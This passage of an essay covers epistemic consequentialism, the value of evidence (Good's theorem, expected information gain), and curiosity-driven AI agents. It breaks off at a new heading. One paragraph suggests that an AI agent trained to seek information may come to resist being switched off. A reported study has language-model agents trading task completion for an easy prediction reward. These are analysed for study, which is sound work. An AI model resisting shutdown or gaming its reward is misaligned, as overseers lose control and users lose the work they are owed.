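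The case goes back to Roderick Firth, and Berker takes this version from Richard Fumerton. Berker expects most people to agree that her belief in God would not be justified, however much she learned afterwards. But a popular theory of what people ought to believe seems to imply that it would be justified.

### Judging beliefs by their results

*Epistemic consequentialism* is the view that what a person ought to believe depends on how much epistemic good results. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism*, a theorist builds such a theory by stating what is good for its own sake, ranking beliefs (or ways of forming them) by how much of that good they lead to, and using the ranking to determine which beliefs are justified. On the most common version, *veritism*, true beliefs are good, false beliefs are bad, and nothing else matters. William James explained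 that both truth and falsehood must count, because someone who cared only about having true beliefs could believe everything, and someone who cared only about avoiding false ones could believe nothing.

The view is attractive because it explains why people should follow their evidence, namely that doing so tends to lead to accurate beliefs. Without some such explanation, the norm looks like a brute fact. Berker finds the same idea in philosophers who otherwise disagree about justification. Alvin Goldman thinks a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, while Laurence BonJour thinks the believer must be able to tell by reflection what supports it. Both treat justification as a means to truth.

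Berker models his objection on a familiar complaint about utilitarianism. If only the total amount of good matters, a surgeon may kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Critics say this ignores the separateness of persons, because the patient who dies gains nothing from the others' survival. Berker thinks epistemic consequentialists likewise ignore the *separateness of propositions*. Whether the scientist is justified in believing in God does not depend on what the belief would help her discover about other matters. He also thinks the mistake is plainer than in ethics. Nearly everyone accepts some trade-offs between people, but he thinks no gain elsewhere can justify a belief.

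Counting only truths worth having doesn't help. *Perspectives, Questions, and Epistemic Value* (2019) proposes that only true answers to relevant questions have fundamental epistemic value, where relevance depends on the inquirer's interests, social role and background assumptions. This removes any need to value knowing the number of "e"s in a library. But the scientist's research questions are surely relevant to her, so the grant would still bring her a large gain in epistemic value.

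### The children in the summerhouse

In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves devised a case in which the gains and losses can be worked out exactly. Emily is walking in a garden and can plainly see a child playing on the grass. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and each may come out in a minute. They can read Emily's mind, and if her credence that there is a child in front of her is *x*, each of them will come out with a chance of 1 − *x*/2. That chance is one half if she is certain that the child is there, and all ten will come out if she is certain that it isn't.

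Emily knows all this and wants accurate credences about all eleven children. The penalty for each credence is the square of its distance from the truth, as in the example of the woman who double-checked her door.

- **She believes her eyes.** She pays nothing for the child on the grass. For each of the others, her best credence is 0.5, which costs 0.5² = 0.25 whether or not the child comes out. Her total is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5.
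- **She is certain that no child is there.** She pays 1 for the child on the grass. But she can also be certain that the other ten will come out, and she will be right. Her total is 1.

The false belief therefore gives her the more accurate set of credences. With *n* children in the summerhouse, her total inaccuracy is 0.25*n* if she holds the true belief and still 1 if she holds the false one, so the false belief gives the more accurate set whenever there are more than four children there.

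A compromise wouldn't help her. If her credence in the child on the grass is *x*, she should expect a total penalty of

(1 − *x*)² + *n*(*x*/2)(1 − *x*/2) = 1 + (*n* − 4)(2*x* − *x*²)/4.

With exactly four children, the total penalty is 1 whatever her credence *x*. With more than four, the penalty rises with *x*, so she does best to have zero credence in what she can see. This seems absurd, and that judgment doesn't depend on a vague sense of how much a research grant is worth.

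### Can a consequentialist refuse the trade?

One response is to count only a belief's direct results. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij and Jeffrey Dunn have answered Berker along these lines, as has Goldman. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an older theory of this kind, which Isaac Levi published in 1967. Levi's scientist decides which hypothesis to accept by considering how likely each is to be true and how informative it would be. She ignores whether accepting one would get her onto a research project. By that standard, the grant and the effect of Emily's belief on the other children are both irrelevant.

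Berker objects that the restriction is arbitrary. If true beliefs are good, it is odd to ignore the ones that come later. He also argues that some bad trades involve no delay. In one example, three plausible statements can't all be true, and a friend who knows the solution tells him that exactly one is false. After a few minutes he gives up and goes back to believing all three, which gives him two true beliefs and one false belief. Even if a false belief is three times as bad as a true one is good, a paradox with enough statements will give the same result.

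A consequentialist who works with credences has a good answer to this. If he is certain of all three statements, his squared-error penalty is 1, because one of them is false. If he is two-thirds confident in each, it is 2 × (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 2/3. So being unsure about all three, as he should be, gives him a lower penalty.

Another of Berker's examples is harder to answer. A man pulls the petals off a daisy and concludes that a woman loves him. He is a superb observer of his own mind, so whenever he forms a belief, he also forms true beliefs about it, such as that he has it and how he came to have it. He then forms true beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. If he forms three about each belief and stops after three rounds, his baseless belief leads to 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 true ones.

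Goldman's theory, *reliabilism*, handles the daisy case by assessing the process that produces a belief, not the single belief. Pulling petals off daisies doesn't reliably lead to the truth about love. Berker replies with someone who, whenever he considers whether a number is prime, concludes that it isn't. He would be right about 92 per cent of the time for numbers up to a million, and more often beyond that, because primes become rarer as numbers get larger. Yet he surely isn't justified in believing that 7 is not prime. Berker sees this as the same trade again, a mistake about 7 in exchange for many truths about other numbers.

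This example is weaker, because every fallible method produces some mistakes along with the truths. Someone who trusts her eyesight will sometimes be wrong, but she isn't sacrificing one belief to another. Believing that a random hundred-digit number isn't prime is also sensible. The belief about 7 looks silly because anyone who understands the question can check such a small number. Berker can stipulate that this man has no way to check, but then the man is less clearly unreasonable.

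Daniel Singer accepts the trade-offs instead, and tries to explain away the intuition against them. Utilitarians often do the same with the surgeon, saying that surgeons willing to kill their patients usually do great harm, so we rightly condemn them even in the rare case where a killing would do good. Similarly, people who believe whatever brings in money usually end up with false beliefs, so we could condemn the habit even when it happens to lead to truths. But this explanation leaves out the scientist's own point of view. When she asks herself whether God exists, the grant may make her wish she believed that he does, but it doesn't help her answer the question.

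Berker prefers to deny that epistemic norms rest on promoting anything. A philosopher can say that people should believe what their evidence supports without saying that this is because doing so leads to truth. John Broome similarly holds that rationality requires people not to believe both a statement and its negation, without claiming that they should comply because something good will result. Truth can still have value on this view. A person who values friendship doesn't betray one friend to make two new ones, and perhaps valuing truth is more like that. But anyone who takes this view can't use the consequentialist's explanation of why evidence matters, and needs another one.

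### Trade-offs in choosing what to study

None of these arguments gives the scientist a reason to avoid trade-offs when she decides what to investigate. Suppose she studies insects, and a foundation will pay for work on beetles but not on moths. If she takes the money, she will learn less about moths and much more about beetles, and nobody will think her irrational. Friedman likewise had to ignore the passers-by to count the windows of the Chrysler Building.

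The religious grant would leave her with a belief that is probably false, while this trade leaves her only ignorant about moths. That difference is not enough to explain why this trade seems harmless. Suppose the religious organisation funded only agnostics. She would then have to suspend judgement on a question that she thinks her evidence settles, which would be irrational even though she would believe nothing false.

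An inquirer may also accept errors in exchange for more truths. Suppose our scientist can identify 500 beetles a day with a printed key that is wrong about one beetle in fifty, or 50 a day with a DNA test that is never wrong. With the key she will get 490 right and 10 wrong. If she only wants to know roughly which species live in a wood, she should use the key, though she knows it will give her some false beliefs. The expected gain in truths is a reason to choose the key, but it isn't evidence about any particular beetle. She should believe that a beetle is a stag beetle because of its jaws, not because the belief would be useful to her survey.

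Andersen and Kappel (2024), in *Epistemic Consequentialism as a Metatheory of Inquiry*, argue that the debate has concentrated on justified belief and neglected what the trade-off cases imply about inquiry. The cases cause some trouble for consequentialism about inquiry too. Suppose a hypnotist could make the atheist believe in God. Visiting him is an action, like using the key, and it would lead to more truths than staying at home. So a consequentialist about inquiry seems to have to recommend the visit, even one who agrees that the resulting belief would be unjustified. The atheist might have a good practical reason to go, but it would be strange to call the visit good inquiry into anything.

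Emily could reduce her penalty to zero by locking the summerhouse, since she would then know that one child was outside and that the other ten would stay inside. But she would have controlled what the children did instead of finding out what they were going to do. Someone who judges inquiries by accuracy alone can't object to this unless they add that the gains must come from discovering how things are.

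### What makes one question better than another

If inquirers may make trade-offs when choosing questions, they need a way to compare what the questions offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* notes that philosophers apply arguments from epistemic value to gathering evidence as well as to belief. Pérez Carballo's *Good Questions* (2018) uses this approach to rank questions, and begins with a bet for money.

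A gambler must predict how two coins will land. The first is fair, and the second has a 70 per cent chance of landing heads. If she is right about both, she wins $5 for heads then tails, $10 for tails then heads, $15 for two tails, and nothing for two heads. Her best bet is tails then heads, which is worth 0.5 × 0.7 × $10 = $3.50. Before she bets, a perfectly reliable oracle offers to tell her how one of the coins will land.

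- **The fair coin.** If the answer is "heads", she switches to heads then tails, which is now worth 0.3 × $5 = $1.50, while her old bet is worth nothing. If it is "tails", she keeps her bet. The question is worth 0.5 × $1.50 = $0.75.
- **The biased coin.** If the answer is "tails", she switches to two tails, which is now worth 0.5 × $15 = $7.50. If it is "heads", she keeps her bet. The question is worth 0.3 × $7.50 = $2.25.

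She should ask about the biased coin, even though she is less certain about the fair one.

Pérez Carballo then replaces the money with accuracy, so a question's value is the gain in accuracy that a person should expect from learning the true answer. How she ranks questions can depend on how she measures accuracy, though he finds that two standard measures usually favour the same question.

He also thinks that accuracy isn't all that matters. Suppose a coin is either fair or biased 80 per cent towards heads, and the two are equally likely at first. It lands heads four times out of five, which raises the probability of bias to about 0.72. The gambler also happens to be 0.72 confident that the coin is exactly five days old. On each matter, the penalty she should expect is

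0.72 × (0.28)² + 0.28 × (0.72)² ≈ 0.20,

and learning the answer would remove it. So accuracy gives her no reason to prefer either question. Yet the question about bias seems better, because a bias would explain the run of heads and the coin's age would not.

To allow for this, Pérez Carballo gives more weight to accuracy about whatever would help explain what she wants to understand. If accuracy about the bias counts double, that question is worth 0.40, while the one about age is still worth 0.20. His rough test of a good explanation is whether it means the event couldn't easily have failed to happen. In his example, a lecturer finds that the pile of student essays on his desk consists entirely of copies of a colleague's paper. Several people may have happened to print the paper just before he collected his essays, or the colleague, tired of waiting for his comments, may have got into his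 office and swapped the piles. Even if the two stories are equally likely, the second is the better explanation, because in the first a delay of a few seconds at the printer would have left him with a different pile.

These weights affect what to ask but not what to believe. Pérez Carballo proves that, as long as every weight is positive, a person can't expect to improve her score by adopting a different credence. The gambler can therefore care more about the coin's bias than its age and still have no incentive to exaggerate her confidence about the bias. The proof assumes that her credences don't influence the facts, so it doesn't cover Emily's case.

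The weights do depend on a goal. If the gambler wanted to know why the coin was so shiny, its age would matter more than its bias. Pérez Carballo ranks questions relative to a particular thing to be explained, and leaves open whether they could be ranked without one. The gambler has to want an explanation of the heads more than of the shine, but she doesn't have to hope that the coin is biased or that it isn't. Her oracle also always tells the truth and takes no effort or resources to consult, whereas an experimenter has to work for her answers, and most of them only make a hypothesis more or less likely.

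## Does choosing the most informative experiment presuppose a goal?

Experiments cost money, so experimenters must decide which answers are worth paying for. Peirce, who worked for the United States Coast Survey, addressed this problem in his short 1879 *Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research*. According to Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013), it is the first known attempt to apply modern economic methods to a problem about scientific knowledge. Peirce asked how much effort to put into each of several investigations, given what greater exactness costs and how useful it is. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, highlights his use of marginal utility, the benefit of a little more of something. Roughly, a laboratory with two projects should keep moving money to the one where an extra dollar does more good, until an extra dollar would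 do equal good in both.

Peirce explains in *§23. Economy of Research* why more precision eventually stops being worth the money. As information becomes fuller and more precise, its value rises more slowly and its cost rises faster. For example, an astronomer who averages independent measurements needs four times as many to halve the likely error. That means three more measurements if she has made one, but 300 more if she has made 100. Peirce adds that on some subjects it may not pay to get any information at all.

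In *§14. The Evaluation of Exactitude*, Peirce mentions a survey of the route from San Francisco to the Mission Dolores by "Phoenix", the pen name of an American humorist. Phoenix relied on a driver's guess for one part of the distance and measured the other at great expense and with absurd precision. If the guess could be 400 metres out and the measurement one metre out, eliminating the one-metre error would barely reduce the uncertainty in the total. If he wanted the total distance, Phoenix should have spent his money on the driver's part. But someone who owned land along the other part might have been delighted with his survey. So Peirce's rule can rank investigations only once someone has decided what to find out and what it is worth.

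### Looking before choosing

In 1957 the British philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why people should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, retells Ayer's example of a racehorse called Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given many further facts. On the theory Ayer was criticising, each probability is correct relative to its evidence, so it is unclear why a gambler should rely on the second.

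The statistician I. J. Good replied in a 1967 note. He proved that someone facing a decision should never expect to do worse by first making a free observation, and should expect to do better if the observation might change her choice.

The logician Janina Hosiasson had earlier used the example of a photographer who must decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday. He can take his pictures only if the weather is fine. Suppose the trip is worth 60 to him if it is fine and −40 if it is wet, and staying at home is worth 0. He thinks fine and wet weather are equally likely, so the expected value of going is 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 10. But he can first read a forecast, which is right 80 per cent of the time whether the day is fine or wet.

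- If the forecast is "fine", going is worth 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 40 = 40, so he goes.
- If it is "wet", going is worth 0.2 × 60 − 0.8 × 40 = −20, so he stays at home and gets 0.

The two forecasts are equally likely, so reading the forecast first is worth 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 0 = 20, twice as much as going without reading it.

Good's proof shows that this was no accident of the numbers:

1. Take the option that looks best now. Its expected utility is the average of what it would be after each possible result, weighted by how likely the results are. For the photographer's trip, this is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (−20) = 10.
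2. After any result, he will choose whatever then looks best. That must be at least as good, by his lights at the time, as the option from step 1, because he can still choose that option.
3. If he expects to do at least as well after every result, he expects to do at least as well on average. He expects to do better if some possible result would make another option look better than the original one.

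In symbols, with *e* for the possible results, *a* for the options and EU for expected utility:

Σₑ P(*e*) maxₐ EU(*a* | *e*) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(*e*) EU(*a* | *e*).

On the left, the chooser picks the best option for each result, while on the right he has to pick one option for all of them.

Others had this idea before Good. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms describes two manuscript pages from the 1920s in which Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem, and Leonard Savage published one in 1954. Torsell shows that Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931, soon after a year in Cambridge. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) credits her with the idea that the later results depend on, which is that evidence is worth as much to a decision-maker as the choices it leads her to make.

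The theorem is about expected value, so true evidence can still leave a person worse off. In one of Pettigrew's examples, someone thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 to her, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so she would stay in. Then she learns that it isn't raining. The average for going out rises to 10, so she goes, finds that it is windy, and gets 6 instead of 8.

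### When free evidence isn't worth having

Good's proof assumes that making the observation does not change the relevant facts. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure that it is. The proof also assumes that the chooser knows she will respond sensibly to what she learns. The theorem would not apply to a compulsive loser who understood the result of the observation perfectly and then picked the worst option.

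Inexact observation causes a less obvious problem. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock whose single hand can point to any of 60 positions, numbered here from 0 to 59. A person who glances at the clock can tell where the hand points only to within one position. She can buy either of two bets, one on an odd number and one on an even number. Each costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Before looking, she thinks each bet has a 50% chance of winning, so she buys neither. Suppose the hand points to 53. After a glance, she knows only that it points to 52, 53 or 54, so she becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even, buys the bet on even and loses. She would lose in the same way wherever the hand pointed, so she can tell in advance that looking will cost her 60 cents.

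Good's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the things she might learn exclude one another, as "fine" and "wet" do, and here they overlap. A critic may say that if she knows her evidence is exactly "52, 53 or 54", she can work out that the hand is on 53. Ahmed and Salow reply that people may not always know exactly what their evidence is. Whether they do is controversial, but if the advice to look before leaping depends on the answer, it is less obvious than it seemed.

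Their other counterexample involves people whose attitude to risk conflicts with standard decision theory. A lottery will draw a number from 1 to 100. Many people would prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble that pays $5 million on 2 to 11, $1 million on 12 to 100, and nothing on 1. Many would also prefer $5 million on 2 to 11 and nothing otherwise to $1 million on 1 to 11 and nothing otherwise. Suppose that before either choice they can learn whether the number is above 11. If it is, both options in each pair pay the same. If it isn't, each choice becomes one between a guaranteed $1 million and a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. Whichever they would then prefer, it conflicts with their current preference in one of the two original choices, and in that choice they would rather not know. Good's decision theory rules out this pattern with an independence axiom, under which outcomes that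 two options share shouldn't affect the choice between them.

Imprecise credences can have a similar effect. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A cautious gambler judges each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning. She prefers a bet on "yellow or black", which has a two-thirds chance of winning, to one on "yellow or red", whose chance could be as low as one third. Suppose she can first learn whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the chance of black could be zero while the chance of red is at least one third, so she would choose "yellow or red". She now thinks that bet is worse, so she would pay not to learn whether the ball is yellow before choosing. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) show that Good's theorem does not carry over to imprecise credences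 on the plausible decision theories now available. They prefer theories that permit people to avoid free evidence to theories that require them to avoid it.

Ahmed and Salow suggest a safer principle: make one's act depend on the answer to a question whenever one can do so without giving anything up. For example, a bettor could program a computer to choose her bet according to what a coin is made of, even if she never finds out herself. If Ahmed and Salow are right, evidence helps a decision-maker by letting her fit her acts to the facts, and she may be able to get that benefit without learning anything.

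### Information without a decision

On Good's account, an experiment that couldn't change any decision is worth nothing, which seems wrong for much of science. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed a measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world and not to reach decisions. It uses Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, called entropy:

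H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* runs over the probabilities of the different possibilities. Someone who is certain has an entropy of 0. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally likely possibilities have 2 bits.

The *expected information gain* of an experiment *x* about an unknown quantity θ is

EIG(*x*) = H(θ) − Σ P(*y* | *x*) H(θ | *y*, *x*),

where the sum runs over the possible results *y*. It is the experimenter's uncertainty about θ now, minus the average uncertainty that she expects to have afterwards. The formula doesn't mention money, patients or any decision, so it looks like a way to rank experiments by information alone.

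In 1979 José Bernardo, a student of Lindley's, showed that it is also an expected utility. *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, a web article with the same title as Bernardo's paper, sets out the argument. Imagine that the scientist's only decision is which probabilities to report once the experiment is over, and that her utility depends on her report *q* and the true value of θ. Bernardo imposed three conditions:

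- She can expect the highest utility only by reporting the probabilities she really has.
- Her utility depends only on the probability she gave to the truth, and not on how she divided the rest among the false possibilities.
- Her utility changes smoothly as her report changes.

Her utility must then have the form

*A* log *q*(θ) + *B*(θ),

where *A* is a positive constant and *B* can be any function of the truth. If she reports honestly, the first term has an expected value of −*A* times her entropy, so reducing her uncertainty raises her utility in proportion. The second term makes no difference to the ranking of experiments. The result may raise or lower her expectation of *B*, but before she sees it, these changes average out to zero. Maximising her expected utility therefore means choosing the experiment with the greatest expected information gain.

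Bernardo thought this was useful because scientists often can't say what their results will be worth. It also means that "pure" information is one utility among many, and that people can reject the conditions that single it out. Suppose two doctors each give a probability of 0.4 to the true cause of a fever. The first divides the remaining 0.6 equally among three other causes, and the second puts all of it on one of them. By the second condition, they must get the same score. If we instead sum the squared errors over the four causes, the first doctor's penalty is 0.48 and the second's is 0.72. A hospital might well prefer the squared errors, since the second doctor would start by treating the wrong disease.

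### A drug and two tests

A company has a drug that is toxic with probability 0.5. The drug works by one of four equally likely mechanisms, and the mechanism is independent of whether the drug is toxic. Test X reveals the mechanism, and test Y reveals whether the drug is toxic. Approving the drug is worth +10 if it is safe and −10 if it is toxic, and rejecting it is worth 0.

If the company wants to know as much as possible about both matters, it should run test X, which provides 2 bits, rather than test Y, which provides 1. But X can't help with the decision, because the drug is as likely to be toxic as safe whatever the mechanism turns out to be. Approving it is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, the same as before the test. After Y, the company approves the drug if it is safe and rejects it if it is toxic, which is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. So the decision value of X is 0 and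 that of Y is 5.

This result comes from the choice of θ, not from the measure of information. If θ is toxicity alone, X provides 0 bits and Y provides 1, so Y is also the more informative test. X was more informative in the first comparison only because somebody had included the mechanism among the things to find out. If they had also included a thousand random digits printed inside the box, opening the box would have provided about 3,322 bits, more than either test.

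Even when toxicity is the only target, the choice of score can change the ranking. Suppose the company can't afford test Y and has to choose between two cheaper ones. The quick test is right 90 per cent of the time. The slow test is inconclusive 40 per cent of the time and otherwise always right. These rates are the same whether the drug is safe or toxic.

| Standard | Quick test | Slow test |
|---|---|---|
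| Expected information about toxicity, in bits | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Expected fall in squared error | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Decision value if approving a toxic drug costs 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Decision value if approving a toxic drug costs 100 | 0 | 3 |

The logarithmic score rewards the complete certainty that the slow test sometimes gives. The squared-error score gives less weight to the last step from 90 per cent to certainty, so it favours the quick test. If a toxic drug would do ten times as much harm, a 10 per cent risk would be too high, and the company would reject the drug whatever the quick test showed.

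### Accuracy and a warm bed

Test X may still be worth running just to know the mechanism. Pettigrew presents a theorem, published by Graham Oddie in 1997, that is the counterpart for accuracy of Good's theorem about decisions. It applies when accuracy is measured by a strictly proper score, meaning one on which a person with coherent credences expects them to score better than any other particular set. If an experiment will tell her which of several mutually exclusive answers is true, she should never expect it to make her credences less accurate, and she should expect it to make them more accurate if it might change them.

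She can, without contradiction, expect her present credences to do better than any other set and still expect to improve them by experimenting. Pettigrew explains that the experiment doesn't commit her to any other particular set. She would adopt one set if the mechanism turned out to be the first and a different set if it turned out to be the second, and a plan that adjusts to the facts can do better than any fixed credences.

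Like Pérez Carballo, Pettigrew lets a person care more about accuracy on some matters than on others. He also uses an exchange rate to compare accuracy with everything else she wants. This settles when the woman who went to check her back door should stop checking. At 98 per cent confidence, she expected a penalty of 0.0196. Suppose each trip to the door takes a minute, and she would give up a minute in a warm bed to reduce that penalty by 0.01. The first trip is worth making. It leaves her 99.99 per cent confident, so a second trip could reduce the penalty by only about 0.0001, and she should stay in bed. Pettigrew thinks people should start, continue and end inquiries by the same standard they use for any other choice, so an inquirer should stop when something else she could do, even making a sandwich, has greater expected utility.

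He calls this approach "totalizing" and claims that it covers everything about when inquiry is rational. The claim is more plausible for someone who already has an exchange rate. Oddie's theorem doesn't supply one, so two people who agree about every probability and use the same score may still disagree about when to go back to bed.

### Five places for a goal

People who choose experiments by a formula can bring in a goal at several points:

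- They choose a target. Chaloner and Verdinelli, in *Bayesian Experimental Design*, discuss a study that gave horses a drug and then took blood samples at 18 different times. Researchers might want to know when the concentration peaks, how high it gets, or the horses' total exposure to the drug, and the best times to take blood may differ for each.
- They choose a score. As the quick and slow tests show, this can matter even when the target is the same.
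- They decide what counts as a cost. Chaloner and Verdinelli also describe a laboratory that routinely used sixty mice to measure the strength of each batch of a drug. Anyone who thinks that a mouse's death counts against an experiment has to decide how many bits would make up for it.
- They choose a time horizon. If knowing the mechanism would let the company develop a second drug worth 8 in ten years' time, test X is worth more than Y to a company that plans that far ahead. Horizon also matters to someone who wants only information. Calibrating an instrument may teach her nothing about toxicity, so if she looks just one step ahead, she will skip it and get useless readings later.
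- They pick the experiment with the highest number and run it. A student can calculate the expected information gain of a hundred experiments for homework without having any reason to do one of them.

Chaloner and Verdinelli, following Lindley's later work, conclude that an experimenter should begin by specifying a utility function that reflects the experiment's purpose. But a purpose in this sense may be no more than an aim, such as finding out whether a drug is toxic.

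### Can someone follow the rule without caring?

Good probabilities aren't enough to determine which question to investigate. Suppose engineers train a weather model with a logarithmic score. The score ranks the model's possible answers to a query, such as whether it will rain in Leeds tomorrow, but it doesn't rank queries about Leeds above queries about York or determine where to put a new rain gauge. If the model could choose its own queries to get the best score, it would do best to ask whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Expected information gain favours queries whose answers are still uncertain, because it measures the expected improvement in the score. But somebody has to decide to compare queries by that improvement and to act on the comparison.

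That somebody need not be the one who carries out the rule. The company could tell a technician to run whichever test on a list has the highest expected information gain about toxicity, and he could follow this instruction much as the parking clerk follows his checklist. (Some proposals for AI systems would similarly use a predictor's probabilities to choose experiments.) The instruction gives him an aim and a criterion for choosing tests, but he doesn't need to have any wishes about the drug.

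Bernardo's result supports this. The term *B*(θ) could represent how much a scientist would like the drug to be safe, or how much a rival company would like it to be toxic. Because that term drops out, they would rank the experiments the same way. Their hopes might tempt them to cheat, but they have no reason to under the formula.

Someone may object that being well informed is itself an outcome, so anyone who maximises information has a preference over outcomes. The reply is the same as for the clerk and his locked cabinet. A technician who moves on to the next test when a machine is out of order has no such preference, though he would have one if he broke into another laboratory to use its machine.

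A more serious difficulty is that *B*(θ) drops out only if the experiment leaves the drug, or whatever else is under study, unchanged. Costello's test provides a full bit of information if he thinks the match is equally likely to be wet or dry, and expected information gain doesn't count the loss of the match against the test. So if a technician's job is to find out whether matches are dry, somebody who wants usable matches should keep that test off the technician's list. The technician doesn't have to want usable matches too, but without that person's wish, choosing the most informative test would be a bad rule.

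A technician who chooses one test at a time from a list like this needs no preference about how the world turns out. This is harder to argue for an inquirer who plans a long series of experiments and can decide how to carry them out. Even if she values only information, she has a reason to keep her laboratory open and funded, and to stop anyone from switching off her equipment. The same might be true of artificial agents trained to seek information.

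## What does an agent rewarded for learning come to pursue?

The technician works from somebody else's list and gains nothing when a test is informative. Since 1990, computer scientists have also built programs that choose their own observations and earn a reward for learning from them. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who pioneered this work, compares them to a baby, who moves its eyes, fingers and tongue to see what happens even when it isn't hungry or thirsty. What the baby learns is useful later, when it does want something.

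### A model and a controller

The program that Schmidhuber describes in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)* has two main parts. A *model* predicts what the program will observe. A separate *controller* chooses what to do, using reinforcement learning, which means that it tries things and comes to favour whatever brings more reward. They work together in a loop:

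1. The controller acts, for example by opening a box.
2. The program compares the model's prediction with what was in the box.
3. A learning algorithm adjusts the model.
4. The program tests the old and new models on the same record of past observations, including the latest one. The controller's reward is the improvement.
5. The controller adjusts its behaviour to earn more of this reward in future.

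In symbols, the reward is

*C*(old model, record) − *C*(new model, record),

where *C* can be the model's total error or the number of bits needed to store the record with the model's help. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, prefers to count bits. Newton's law of gravity takes few bits to write down and saves a great many in a record of falling apples, so discovering it would earn a large reward.

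This is an *intrinsic reward* because it depends on the program's own learning rather than on success at an outside task. According to *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022), engineers either add such a reward to one for an outside task or use it alone.

Schmidhuber describes a room of red and blue boxes. Each red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box contains random noise. The model improves only when the controller opens a red box, so the controller learns to open the next unopened red one.

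### The noisy TV and the dark room

Schmidhuber's first version, in 1990, rewarded the controller for the model's prediction errors, since the model may have something to learn where it predicts badly. In 1991 he switched to rewarding improvement in the model's predictions, usually called learning progress. A 1995 version used information gain, which Lindley had used to rank experiments.

To compare these rewards, imagine a program that spends each minute in one of three rooms, predicting whether a lamp will light. In the dark room the lamp never lights. In the TV room it lights at random half the time, like static on a screen. The program knows how the lamp behaves in both rooms. The third room has four levers, each of which either always lights the lamp or never does, and at the start the program doesn't know which. The program's error is the squared penalty from the back-door example.

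| Reward | Dark room | TV room | Lever room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (1 minus the error) | 1 a minute | 0.75 a minute | 0.75 for each new lever, then 1 a minute |
| Prediction error | 0 | 0.25 a minute | 0.25 for each new lever, then 0 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0 | 1 bit for each new lever, then 0 |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0 | 0.25 for each new lever, then 0 |

Over ten minutes, a program rewarded for its errors gets 2.5 in the TV room and only 1 in the lever room, so it watches static. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*. A program rewarded for accuracy gets 10 in the dark room and 9 in the lever room, so it stays in the dark room. This is the *dark-room problem*, which philosophers first raised against theories on which brains try to minimise surprise, because those theories seem to imply that people would shut themselves in a dark cupboard.

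With either of the last two rewards, the program pulls all four levers. Schmidhuber calls both the dark and the static "boring", because neither allows further progress.

Information gain and learning progress can differ. An ideal reasoner would learn nothing by thinking again about old observations, because it would already have drawn every conclusion from them. A real program can still find a shorter description of its old observations, and Schmidhuber's scheme rewards it for doing so. The scheme gives no reward for a pattern the program is too limited to detect, even if a better learner could find it.

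The best-known success of rewarding novelty came in 2018, when Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced *random network distillation*. One neural network has fixed random settings, and a second learns to predict its output for each screen of a video game. The second network makes large errors on unfamiliar screens, and those errors are the reward. This helped a program exceed the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player must take many actions before scoring any points.

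None of these rewards refers to a particular question. Schmidhuber's controller may drop a hard problem as soon as easier ones yield more reward, and if the supply of red boxes is endless, it can go on opening them forever. It has a criterion for selecting observations but doesn't need to settle anything in particular. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity* instead proposes building machines with "specific curiosity", which is closer to that of a detective who wants to know who took the necklace.

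### A language model builds a dark room

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, rewarded language models for predicting what they would observe next. The models had 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters and carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Completing a task earned 10 points. The prediction reward depended on how much a model's accuracy changed from one step to the next and could total at most 0.1 per attempt, so it looked too small to do harm.

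Yet in ALFWorld, every run that kept this reward with the standard training method ended with an agent that predicted almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. Wang traces the collapse to how the method compares a group of attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.

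Suppose four attempts all fail and earn 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 for prediction. The average is 0.03 and the standard deviation about 0.022, so the best attempt scores about 1.3. If one attempt in a group of four had completed the task and the others had earned nothing, it would have scored about 1.7. The method therefore gives a slightly more predictable failure almost as high a score as a success. Making the prediction reward ten times smaller would not change the scores of the four failed attempts, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. Wang tried three sizes of reward over a tenfold range, and each time the models ended up completing at most 1 per cent of tasks. When he removed only the division by the standard deviation, performance returned to the level of models trained without the prediction reward.

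So the dark room came from the reward and the training method together. In these experiments, rewarding progress avoided the collapse, but the models still did worse at their tasks. Wang is an independent researcher, and some of his comparisons rest on one or two training runs, but the arithmetic of the division is easy to check.

### Paying for progress on a sealed test

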